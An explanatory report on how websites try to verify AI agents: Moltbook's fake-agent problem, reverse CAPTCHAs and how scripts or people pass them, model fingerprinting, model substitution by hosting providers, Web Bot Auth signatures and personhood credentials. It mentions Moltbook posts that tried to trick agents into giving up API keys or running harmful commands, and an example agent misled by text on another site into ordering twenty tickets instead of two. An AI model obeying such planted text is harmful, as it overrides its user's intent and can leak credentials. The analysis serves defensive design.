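Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, found a way into Moltbook's database soon after the launch. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners. Nagli said he had got his own agent to register a million accounts, and that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Posting required only an API key, a secret string sent with each request to identify the account, and a person could send one as easily as an agent could.

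Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

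An unplanned outage let Li check the method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than usual, as would be expected if people were actively running those accounts.

But timing doesn't show who wrote a post. If Ada tells her agent to post something immediately, the post breaks the regular pattern even though the agent chooses the words. A script that publishes Ada's own writing every four hours looks autonomous. Li also found no significant link between an account's timing and signs of human direction in its posts, such as promotional language. Moltbook couldn't use the method to vet a new account, which has no history.

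Moltbook added a test in early February. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that agents must now solve a CAPTCHA to post, but that people can get past it by hand or with a language model. A copy of Moltbook's instructions to agents, on skills.cat's *moltbook bot* page, describes a maths problem that an agent may have to solve before its post becomes visible. Agents that Moltbook trusts can skip it.

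### Puzzles for bots

Other developers were making their own reverse CAPTCHAs. One built MoltBotcha because Moltbook claimed to be for AIs only but did nothing to enforce it. The maker of another, Clawptcha, wrote on Product Hunt's *Clawptcha* page that the new platforms for OpenClaw agents had inspired him.

MoltCaptcha is an add-on that an agent can use to test another agent. ClawKit's *moltcaptcha* page describes its puzzles as a mixture of creative writing and arithmetic. The agent being tested has to write a text of a given length whose ASCII values add up to a given total. ASCII is a standard system that gives every character a number, so "cat" adds up to 99 + 97 + 116 = 312. Few people could do this quickly, but a program can keep changing letters until the sum is right.

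BOTCHA, a separate project from MoltBotcha, tests both speed and reasoning. By default, the visitor must compute five SHA-256 hashes within half a second and also answer three questions meant for language models. SHA-256 is a standard calculation that turns any data into a string of fixed length, and most programming languages have a ready-made function for it.

Clawptcha relies mostly on speed and precision. In one test, the visitor must click a button within 100 milliseconds of its appearance, while people take about 250 milliseconds on average. Another requires a click five seconds after a timer starts, give or take a millisecond. Other tests require the visitor to split a number into its prime factors or to complete a chain of five hashes within a second.

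An obvious weakness of most of these puzzles is that a script can solve them. Xu and colleagues, who designed a reverse CAPTCHA called aCAPTCHA, say that ten lines of code are enough to solve MoltCaptcha or any of four similar projects. Clawptcha's own guide shows how to fetch and answer its factoring challenge in a few lines of Python. The puzzle Pechnicki describes in *Why I Built a CAPTCHA That Only Bots Can Solve* is also well suited to scripts, because the visitor applies a list of fixed operations to some text, such as reversing it and then encoding it.

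An AI agent may do worse than a script. An agent that works from screenshots usually needs seconds to react to a new page, so it can't click a button within a tenth of a second unless it writes or downloads a script. BOTCHA provides software that solves its challenges automatically, so an agent that installs it passes the speed test by using a program somebody else wrote.

The puzzles don't always exclude people. Clawptcha advertises a human pass rate of 0.01% but doesn't explain how this was measured. One sample answer in its guide is "3,7", the factors of 21, which many people could work out in the five seconds allowed.

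Questions that require a language model make a better test. The programming library agentproof hides an instruction in garbled text and checks whether the visitor can recover it and carry it out. Its documentation describes this as a test of what the visitor can do, which is a more modest claim than proving that the visitor is an AI agent. The modest claim is easier to defend because even a simple script can send the garbled text to a language model and return the answer.

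A security review on ClawHub's *MoltCaptcha* (2026) page recommends treating a pass as a game or an extra signal, and not using it to control access. MoltCaptcha's instructions describe posting results publicly so agents can build a reputation. According to the review, the code only checks that the name supplied with an answer matches the name of the agent under test. Anyone who knows the name could supply it.

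### Humans, scripts and agents

Xu and colleagues published aCAPTCHA in March 2026 to fix the problem with scripts. They wrote that no platform for agents could check that its users were agents. Moltbook had by then added a puzzle for this purpose, but people could solve it by hand, so it would not have met their standard.

aCAPTCHA sorts visitors into humans, scripts and agents, according to three abilities that a site can test from outside. Action, x, means doing things in the relevant setting, such as sending requests to a website. Reasoning, r, means understanding text, drawing inferences and planning. Memory, s, means keeping information from one round of the test to the next. Each ability counts as 1 if the visitor can use it within a time limit τ and 0 if not.

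People have all three abilities, but Xu and colleagues argue that people can't use them fast enough. The time limit has to be much longer than an agent needs and much shorter than a person needs. This gives the following classification.

| Visitor | Action | Reasoning | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, within the time limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejected |
| Script with fixed rules | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rejected |
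| Script that only passes text to a language model | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | Rejected |
| AI agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | Admitted |

The classification depends only on what visitors can do, because a website can't inspect their internal workings. Xu and colleagues accept that a script becomes an agent if someone adds the abilities it lacks.

This lets in some very simple programs. Suppose a programmer writes a script, slightly longer than the ten-line one that could solve MoltCaptcha, that downloads each question, sends it to a language model along with the earlier questions, and posts the reply to the site. The script can act, reason and remember, so it counts as an agent. But it follows fixed steps, and all the reasoning happens in a model that the programmer may have rented for a fraction of a cent.

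### The three rounds

In each round of aCAPTCHA, the site sends a dense technical text and a question about it. The texts come from five fields, including biochemistry, cybersecurity and food safety, and average 682 tokens (about 510 English words). The visitor has 15 seconds, plus an allowance for network delay, to send back a short answer. A wrong or late answer ends the session.

A published example for the first round gives the visitor a laboratory report on five enzymes with unusual readings and asks which enzyme's reading held up when the laboratory repeated the test. The answer is PFK1, but the report also mentions an early conclusion that pointed to a different enzyme. The designers included this so that a visitor who reads only part of the text might get the answer wrong.

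The text in the second round refers to the first round's answer without repeating it, for example as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". The third text draws on both earlier rounds. A visitor that has forgotten what it read, or that has sent each text to a different helper, should therefore get stuck.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 sets of three texts for the prototype, with three questions for each text. Each session uses one set and one question per text. A script with a list of the answers to all 180 questions (20 × 3 × 3) could pass every session without understanding the texts. Xu and colleagues argue that a large number of combinations makes it impractical to prepare answers in advance, but the 540 possible sessions (20 × 3³) all use the same 180 questions. A site could prevent this attack by constantly writing new texts, and Xu and colleagues recommend retiring a text once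 outsiders have seen it.

They also propose a version in which two agents test each other with freshly written challenges, so there is no fixed list of questions to learn. But each agent would have to read a stranger's text closely before knowing anything about the stranger, and 10a Labs found posts on Moltbook that tried to trick agents into handing over their API keys or running harmful commands.

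### What the proof assumes

Xu and colleagues describe aCAPTCHA as a security game, following the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA. The site picks a challenge at random and gives it to the visitor, who wins by answering correctly within time τ. The test is "(τ, ε)-secure" if no visitor lacking any of the three abilities can win with probability greater than ε.

The proof of security assumes that any visitor lacking one of the abilities has a probability of at most ε of solving a challenge in time. But winning the game means solving a challenge in time, so the theorem is almost the same as the assumption. The 2003 proof for MATCHA was more substantial because it tied success on the test to a different and harder problem.

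A second theorem puts a genuine agent's probability of passing at 1 − δ or higher, where δ covers wrong answers and slow replies. Xu and colleagues say that the value of δ has to come from experiments.

The evidence for aCAPTCHA has to come from trials showing that agents pass while people and scripts fail. Xu and colleagues didn't test scripts, because they considered the design enough to exclude them. They relied on a calculation to argue that people would fail.

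### The timing sum

A person who reads a text of L tokens and types an answer of A tokens needs at least

L/5.0 + 0.35 + A/0.9 seconds.

The 5.0 is a typical reading speed in tokens per second, and 0.9 is a typical typing speed. The 0.35 is the least time a person needs to choose a response. With the average text of 682 tokens and an answer of 10 tokens, the sum is

682/5.0 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 = 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds.

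The agent that Xu and colleagues tested took a median of 7.1 seconds per round, about 21 times faster than the estimate for a person. The 15-second limit falls between the two times. Even the shortest text, at 352 tokens, would take a person about 82 seconds. This estimate assumes average reading and typing speeds and leaves out the time needed to understand a difficult text, but even someone who read and typed twice as fast would be far too slow.

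No people have taken the test. Xu and colleagues simulated 500 human attempts using assumed reading speeds and thinking times, and got a median of about 250 seconds per round. All the simulated people read the whole text before answering, so the simulation can't show how well a person would do with a different method.

The trials with agents were also small. Xu and colleagues ran 20 sessions with one agent, Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a description of the task and the site's address, but no special software. In 18 of the 20 sessions, it took no more than 15 seconds to answer each round it reached.

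Xu and colleagues call this a pass rate of 90%, but that figure reflects only whether the answers were on time. Some sessions ended early because the agent answered incorrectly. The researchers recorded 47 rounds, while 18 complete three-round sessions would have needed 54. If they recorded at least one round of every session, at most 13 of the 20 sessions can have reached the third round, so the real pass rate was no higher than 65%.

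The prototype seems to have rejected a capable agent at least a third of the time, though a newer model would probably answer more accurately.

### People who don't read the text

The limit of 148 seconds doesn't apply to someone who searches the text instead of reading it. One question about the laboratory report is which alert tier the unusual enzyme belonged to. A person could search for "tier", find the phrase "alert tier 'amber'" and type "amber". At the speeds that Xu and colleagues assume, reading the question takes about four seconds, typing the two words about three, and reading the phrase less than one. The total is about eight seconds, roughly as long as the agent took.

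The enzyme question is a little harder. A search for "replicate" first finds an enzyme whose result didn't hold up, and then PFK1. A careful person might take slightly more than 15 seconds, but would easily finish within the 30-second limit that Xu and colleagues use in their example of one agent testing another.

This shows that 148 seconds isn't a true lower limit, though not that a person could pass all three rounds, since the later texts refer to earlier answers only indirectly. The tier question also breaks one of the designers' rules, that a keyword search should not be enough to find an answer. A script could find the answer with the same search.

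### Slow agents

Suppose Ada runs a small language model on an old laptop. The model answers every question correctly but takes 40 seconds each time, so aCAPTCHA rejects it, even though it is an AI agent by any ordinary description. Under the formal definition, the agent has none of the three abilities because it can't use any of them within the time limit, which puts it in the same class as a human.

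Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may reject agents with smaller models or slow connections. They calculate that a site could set the limit anywhere from 16 to 89 seconds and still admit over 95% of agents and under 5% of people. The figure for agents is based only on speed in the trials of Claude Code, and the figure for people comes from the simulation. A limit of 60 seconds would admit Ada's laptop but would also give people much more time to search the text or ask another model for help.

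Xu and colleagues expect the gap between agents and people to widen as models get faster. That would be an advantage over ordinary CAPTCHAs, which get weaker as models improve. However, faster models won't necessarily make reverse CAPTCHAs reliable, because some agents run on older models and people can use the faster ones too.

### People who borrow a model

In *Prove you are a robot*, a Hacker News thread about another reverse CAPTCHA, one commenter objected that people can use tools. A person who can't read 682 tokens in 15 seconds can paste them into a chatbot.

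Xu and colleagues reply that any human involvement would make the process too slow, and that if the model does everything itself, it is an agent. The first claim is doubtful, because copying and pasting doesn't require reading, and an answer that takes a model seven seconds leaves eight for the person. Someone with a keyboard shortcut for copying the text could probably do this in time, although nobody seems to have tested it.

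The second part of the reply is correct but doesn't help a site that wants to exclude people. A man who wants to post on a forum for agents could have an agent pass the test in less than a minute, then use the account to write every post himself. This is a relay, like paid CAPTCHA-solving services, except that here a person uses a machine to pass.

When an agent passes the test, BOTCHA gives it a link for "your human", who can click it to get access in a browser. This has legitimate uses, such as letting an owner look at a dashboard that the agent has unlocked. But a site that relies on BOTCHA can't assume that the visitor after the test is the one that took it.

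The problem is hard to avoid because the test checks for an ability rather than a secret, and anyone with access to a capable model can use it to read quickly.

### What a pass shows

A visitor who passes aCAPTCHA has probably had access to a capable language model for up to 45 seconds. It could also have known the answers in advance or found them by searching, but better questions would make both less likely. Even a perfect version of the test would not show which agent had passed, who owned it or what it intended to do. Xu and colleagues agree that a pass does not establish a lasting identity and that the test cannot exclude a capable agent with hostile aims.

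A ticket site that adopted such a test would admit Ada's agent, but it would also admit a tout's fleet of agents and turn Ada away if she tried to buy a ticket herself.

Moltbook has similar problems with genuine agents. *When Agents Talk* classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks as toxic, manipulative or malicious, though it warns that the manipulative category may be too broad. It points out that the dangers are the same whether an agent or a person is behind a post. People write the files that set an agent's personality and goals, so someone can run a real agent to steal other agents' credentials, and that agent would pass a test that excludes people.

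A reverse CAPTCHA also cannot show how many agents are behind a group of accounts, because the same model can take the test for a million of them. On 31 January, before Moltbook introduced its puzzle, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute. A puzzle for every post would have slowed the spammer down and used some of their computing power, but a limit on posts per account would have been simpler.

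In March 2026, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Dallas Express' *Meta acquires social network designed for AI agents* quotes an internal post in which the Meta executive Vishal Shah praised Moltbook's team for creating a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". A link to an owner gives other users someone to hold responsible, which passing a reading test cannot do.

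### Yampolskiy's proof of access

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already proposed using a CAPTCHA solely to demonstrate access to an AI. In *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2012), he imagined an inventor who has secretly built an AI as intelligent as a person. She wants credit but fears that governments or companies will steal the AI if she shows it to anyone. She needs something like a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

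Yampolskiy's solution was a "SuperCAPTCHA" made of a huge number of problems that require human-level intelligence. In one example, the inventor has two minutes to label and describe 100 billion random images. If all seven billion people then alive had shared the work, each would have had to describe about 14 images, at just over eight seconds per image. Many people couldn't have taken part, and nobody could have organised the work in time. Yampolskiy argued that if the inventor succeeds, people can't have done the work.

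Nobody could check 100 billion descriptions either, so human graders would check a random sample. If one description in 20 were bad, a random sample of 100 would include no bad ones only about 0.6% of the time. Each good description the graders find therefore makes the inventor's claim more believable.

The SuperCAPTCHA avoids some of aCAPTCHA's difficulties. A 15-second limit excludes humans only if one person works alone in a particular way, whereas the SuperCAPTCHA is too large for any group of people to solve by any method. Borrowing a model isn't cheating, because the inventor wants the test to prove access to a model.

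Yampolskiy's argument assumes that the only possible solvers are people and the inventor's new AI. That was reasonable in 2012, but many commercial models can now describe images. Someone who passed the test today might have rented an enormous amount of computing power. To prove that she had a new invention, the inventor would need problems that existing models can't solve, and new ones each time those models improved.

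### Browser Use goes back to keys

Browser Use, a company whose software lets AI agents operate web browsers, tried out a reverse CAPTCHA so that agents could open accounts without help from their owners. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes the puzzle as a maths problem with random symbols and capitals scattered through the text and the numbers written in another language.

In the published example, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour. A bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour until they meet. The trains meet after 100/118 hours, so the bird flies 116 × 100/118, or about 98.31 miles. The arithmetic is easy once the visitor has decoded the text, which gives the numbers in Toki Pona, an invented language in which "luka" means five.

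The puzzle's author explained on Hacker News that the company wanted to let in everyone's agents while stopping simple scripts from collecting API keys in bulk. He didn't mind if a few people got through with the help of tools, and people could also sign up in the normal way. The puzzle only had to make each new account a little harder for a script to create. It was also partly a joke. A bonus challenge offered a free business plan to the first agent to find a fast method for the travelling salesman problem, which would settle P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics.

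In August 2026 Browser Use retired the puzzle. Secilmis doesn't give a reason, but the post now has instructions for users to create an API key and give it to their agent. A key works equally well for slow and fast agents, and it lets the company see whose account an agent is using. Agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can instead use a payment system called x402. BOTCHA also accepts x402, and an agent can pay a tenth of a cent for a pass instead of solving a puzzle.

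## Which agent is it? Recognition by answers and proof by a secret key

A counterparty that knows it is dealing with an AI agent will often want to know which one. It could ask the agent chosen questions, as a CAPTCHA does, and try to recognise the AI model from the answers. Or it could check for a secret key, as Browser Use decided to do when it retired its puzzle.

### Recognising a model by its answers

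Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "Which model are you?" ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini every time. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, explain that developers often train models on text from other models, and a model can learn the wrong name from that text. A developer can also put a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

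A model's other answers are more revealing. Researchers call a recognisable pattern in them a fingerprint. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes this from a watermark, which a developer builds into a model's output on purpose.

Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt. Their 50 or so candidates included questions about who created the model, sentences in mixed languages, and harmful requests, which models tend to refuse in characteristic words. They chose eight and trained a small neural network to identify which of 42 model versions had given the answers. It was right 95.3% of the time, even when tested with system prompts that were not in its training data. With only three questions, its accuracy was about 90%.

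Newer methods can work with very short answers. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to name things such as a smell, a poet or a villain, in one word each. Models often agree, but a model that gives an unusual answer, such as "petrichor" where most say "lavender", will probably give it again. The method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from forty answers and 54.5% of the time from ten.

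CAPTA is a multiple-choice test that a website can present as a CAPTCHA. It measures a model's preferences rather than its ability, so it has no right answers and can distinguish between equally capable models. In one question, the visitor picks a shape for the player tokens in a board game. Four models all chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. When Yan and colleagues removed that option, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always chose the knight, Claude Sonnet 5 the thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash the cone and Kimi K2.6 the car.

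To turn such habits into an identification, the tester first puts each question to every known model many times. The estimated probability that a model picks a given option is

(c + 1) / (T + J),

where c is the number of times the model picked it, T is the number of trials and J is the number of options. Adding one to each count keeps an answer that the tester has never seen from ruling a model out completely. Asked 20 times for a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. With seven colours, the probability of "red" is 21/27 for DeepSeek and 1/27 for Claude, so that one answer is 21 times as likely to come from DeepSeek. "Blue" fits Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna equally well, but the board-game question tells those two apart. The tester multiplies the probabilities over all the questions and names the model with the highest product.

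With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials. Yan and colleagues also tried it on four real agent programs, each running on seven models in turn. Accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30 answers collected over three visits. None of these agents refused to answer, but they had installed an add-on for the service that warned them to expect a check. Agents that used the service without the add-on sometimes needed their user's approval before answering.

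Yan and colleagues present this as a danger to the agent, because a hostile site that knows which model the agent uses can choose the hidden instructions most likely to mislead it.

A site may not need to ask questions to identify an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a classifier could recognise the model behind a browser agent from its actions on the page, roughly ten times as often as chance. The classifier was much worse at flagging models it had no record of as unknown.

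### What blurs a fingerprint

Changing the system prompt changes the answers. When Parikh added "You are a helpful assistant", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, and a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. CAPTA was least reliable at identifying Claude Sonnet 5 inside OpenClaw, which adds a notice that outside content is untrusted. It identified that combination 67.1% of the time from ten answers and 96.5% from 30. Asking more questions can evidently recover much of the lost accuracy, provided the visitor keeps answering.

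Fine-tuning makes it less clear whether two models count as the same one. LLMmap was least accurate on Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with closely related ones, such as a version that another company had trained further. Whether that confusion counts as an error depends on why the tester wants to identify the model.

New models are also a problem for Parikh's method, which always picks the most similar model it has on file. Yan and colleagues tested a version of CAPTA that could classify a model as unknown. With 20 models on file and five not, it recognised unknown models about 90% of the time, but it also rejected about 5% of visits from known ones.

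An agent can also send different steps of a task to different models, so its answers may not match any single model's fingerprint. And a tout who wants to hide the model buying his tickets could have another model answer the questions, much as he could pay a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The fingerprint would then correctly identify the model that answered, which had no part in buying the tickets.

Imitation is harder to deal with. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider can tune a cheaper model to pass as a stronger one in such tests.

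### Is the service running the model it advertises?

Much of this research is meant for customers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that advertises one model but secretly runs another, such as a smaller, cheaper version, while the customer sees only the replies.

Parikh audited 96 services that hosted 13 freely available models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The audit cost $7.20. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One of the other four looked like the right model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and two remained unresolved.

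The last host advertised Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Gemma 4, a Google model, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The model's usual answer when asked its name was Gemma. For three test messages, the host charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), the same counts that other hosts charge for with Gemma 4. Hosts of the real Maverick charge for 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Within days, the service had disappeared from OpenRouter. On the day of the audit, four in ten requests for Maverick that left the choice of host to OpenRouter appear to have gone to this host.

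The three kinds of evidence together are much stronger than token counts alone. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a test based on token counts worked perfectly during development but recognised only half of the related models in a fresh sample.

When dishonest services are rare, audits, like bot detectors, can accuse more honest services than dishonest ones. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 models and reached an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that the test wrongly accuses 7.3% of honest services and misses 7.3% of substitutions. If only one of Parikh's 96 services was dishonest, a test with that error rate would falsely accuse about seven of the other 95. An auditor could reduce false accusations by setting a stricter threshold, but would then miss more substitutions.

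A dishonest provider can also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in ten, only about four of an auditor's 40 answers will come from that model. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as the hard case, since it saves the provider money and leaves most replies unchanged.

### One model, many agents

Suppose the ticket site had a test that nobody could fool. Ada's agent answers ten questions, and the site learns that it runs on Claude Sonnet 5. Many other agents run on the same model, perhaps including every agent in the tout's fleet. If a fifth of 500 visiting agents run on it, the site can't tell those 100 apart. It also doesn't know who runs them, and it can't recognise Ada's agent when it comes back.

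More detailed fingerprints help only a little. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries to recognise the agent product instead of the model, from traces in its connection, web requests and browser use. Parikh cites a method called FLIPS that identifies combinations of model and system prompt, and could tell 237 of them apart with 96% accuracy. But a company that sells shopping agents will probably give every customer's agent the same software and much the same prompt, and a tout can copy both.

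A fingerprint is a set of behavior patterns that anything built the same way will share. To identify a particular agent or its operator, the site needs something that others can't copy.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature relies on a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. The owner signs a message by using the message and the private key to calculate a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody has a practical way to make a valid signature without the private key.

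A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this can work. The public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the owner calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. If someone had changed the message to "5", the remainder would not match it. Anyone could work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far too large to split.

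*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), also known as RFC 9421, is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for signing parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth applies this standard to automated visitors. The current draft of Web Bot Auth, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), is by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google.

### One signed request, step by step

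Suppose a company called Shopper runs Ada's agent, and the agent wants to open a page on the ticket site.

1. Shopper has already made a pair of keys. It publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website, shopper.example, and keeps the private key to itself.
2. The agent's software prepares the request and adds a line that gives shopper.example as the place to find the key.
3. The software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include that line and either the ticket site's name or the full address of the page. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a short identifier for the key and the label "web-bot-auth".
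4. It signs all of this with the private key and sends the request.
5. The ticket site fetches the file from shopper.example over an encrypted connection and finds the key with the matching identifier. It can save a copy for later visits.
6. The site checks the signature and the expiry time, then decides how to treat the visitor.

Bots have long been able to name themselves in a line of text called the User-Agent, but anyone can copy that line. A tout can also write "shopper.example" in his requests, but he can't make a signature that matches the key published at that domain.

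The check can also end without an answer, for instance when shopper.example is offline. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a visit as unverified rather than invalid.

If the agent signs only the site's name, the signature is valid for any request to that site until it expires. Somebody who obtained the agent's request for a seating plan could attach the same signature to an order. The signature in the draft's example lasts 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. According to Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends about one minute.

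Shopper can limit the damage by also signing the type of request and the page address. The details of an order, such as the number of seats, are usually in the body of the request. To protect them, Shopper has to add and sign a digest, a short code computed from the body. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but a ticket seller would have good reason to require it.

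### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the IETF later set up a working group for it. Elimelech lists 30 April 2026 as the group's target for submitting its main specifications for approval. The work seems to be running late, since Meunier and Major were still revising their individual draft in August and the working group's first version appeared in September. That version is a work in progress and expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

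Companies are already adopting the standard, though it isn't final. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category called "signed agents" for agents that act for individual users, as opposed to bots that do one job for one company. The first signed agents included ChatGPT agent and agents that use Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* names Vercel, Shopify, Visa and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore among the adopters.

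Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it protects, and a site can also check them itself. Edge, which sells bot protection, calls adoption of signatures "early and uneven" and points out that Google signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from Googlebot, which indexes pages for its search engine.

Most requests therefore arrive unsigned, and Meunier and Major stress that a site learns nothing from the lack of a signature. But Edge's sample code blocks any visitor with a low human-likeness score and no verified signature, and a comment in the code describes such visitors as "automation that refused to identify itself". Some of them will be people who were wrongly given low scores.

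### Hard cases

If a thief copies Shopper's private key, the requests he signs will pass every check, because a signature proves only that the signer had the key. When Shopper discovers the theft, it can remove the key from its published file, but sites that have saved a copy of the file will keep accepting the key until they refresh their copy. In the draft's example, they can keep a copy for 24 hours, and Shopper has no way to warn them sooner. Shopper can restore the old level of protection by switching to a new key.

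A key can also have many legitimate users, and Shopper may well sign for all its customers with the same one. If the tout is also a customer, his agent's signature is as valid as that of Ada's agent, and proves only that the request came through Shopper. Cloudflare notes that the method does not identify individual users. That is partly deliberate, because a separate key for each person would let sites track people across websites. Shopper can presumably tell its customers apart, so the site can complain to Shopper about the tout. Blocking Shopper altogether would also block Ada.

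Suppose Ada runs the agent on her own laptop and has its private key. She could write a request by hand and sign it, and the site would accept the signature. So a valid signature doesn't prove that an AI was involved. Meunier and Major don't claim that it does. Their definition of an agent covers any software that sends signed web requests, and one of their examples is curl, a simple tool for fetching web pages. A forum like Moltbook couldn't rely on these signatures to keep people out. Ada would have a harder time signing her own requests if Shopper kept the key on its own servers, but she might still be able to take over the remote browser mid-visit.

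A genuine key can belong to an agent that behaves badly. Say Ada asks for two tickets, and her agent, misled by text on another website, orders twenty. The signature is valid. If it covers the digest of the order, it is good evidence that Shopper's software ordered twenty, which could help to settle a dispute. It doesn't show that Ada wanted them. Browserbase announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. Browserbase can vouch for its customers, but the signature adds no evidence that their agents' intentions are good. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows neither that an agent is benign nor that anyone authorised the request.

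A second signature doesn't change this. If Ada's agent uses another company's remote browser, the agent and the browser can both sign the request. The signatures give the site evidence that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other specifications.

### Who keeps the list?

Anyone can publish a key, including a tout. A valid signature from an address the site doesn't know therefore gives it little reason to trust the signer, and somebody has to decide which addresses deserve trust. Many sites will leave that decision to Cloudflare.

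Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signed requests are the right foundation, but objects that Cloudflare's version puts the company in charge of both judging agents and letting them in. The journalist Mathew Ingram raises similar doubts about Cloudflare's plan for an index of approved agents in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it sells a remote browser for agents that competes with Browserbase's. It therefore helps decide how websites treat its competitors' customers.

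Cloudflare replies that nobody has to use its list. It has proposed a simple format for registries, which are lists of the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write a registry, and any site can import one or more. A companion draft, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), also defines a standard card on which an operator can describe its agent. The protocol itself works even if an agent and a site have had no previous contact.

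This is a good answer to the charge that Web Bot Auth technically depends on Cloudflare, but it is less convincing about what will happen in practice. If most sites import the same one or two lists, whoever keeps those lists will decide which agents can do business on much of the web, and an agent Ada wrote herself may not be on any of them.

A site could avoid the lists by accepting every valid signature and judging each address by its record. But the tout can abandon an address once it has a bad reputation and set up another, which the protocol isn't designed to prevent. The more generously the site treats new agents, the more he gains by switching. If it treats them strictly, Ada's homemade agent has to build a reputation before it can buy two tickets.

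## Who stands behind the agent? Proof of a person and delegated permission

The ticket site can tell from Shopper's signature which company sent the request, but it learns nothing about Ada. The seller wants to know that the purchase is for one real fan and that she authorised it. An agent can prove one of these things without the other. A tout's agent may have his permission to buy two tickets, even though he is using his fortieth account. Ada's agent may be able to prove that it acts for a real person and still spend twice what she allowed.

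Both claims can rest on credentials, which are digitally signed statements the holder can show. But the credentials come from different sources and reveal different things about Ada.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real without saying who they are. An issuer, such as a government or a company, gives a personhood credential to anyone it believes to be a real person who doesn't already have one from that issuer. The proposal relies on the researchers' claim that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

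When someone enrols, the issuer has to check that she is human and has not enrolled before. It can ask for an existing document such as a passport, which is much harder to obtain in quantity than a library card. It can measure a body part, such as the iris, and compare the result with those of earlier applicants. Or it can ask people already enrolled to vouch for her, though someone with several separate circles of friends might enrol once through each.

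Adler and colleagues set two requirements for such a system. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, which expires or needs renewed checks so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. Nobody must be able to use the credential to trace a person from one website to another, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that nobody has to depend on a single one. If a ticket site accepts credentials from three issuers and allows two tickets per credential, one person can buy six.

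### Counting to two without learning a name

Suppose Ada enrols with an issuer that checks passports, and the ticket site allows two tickets per credential.

1. Ada's phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer checks her passport, notes that its holder has enrolled, and lets her add one public key to a list of valid keys. It doesn't have to record which key is hers.
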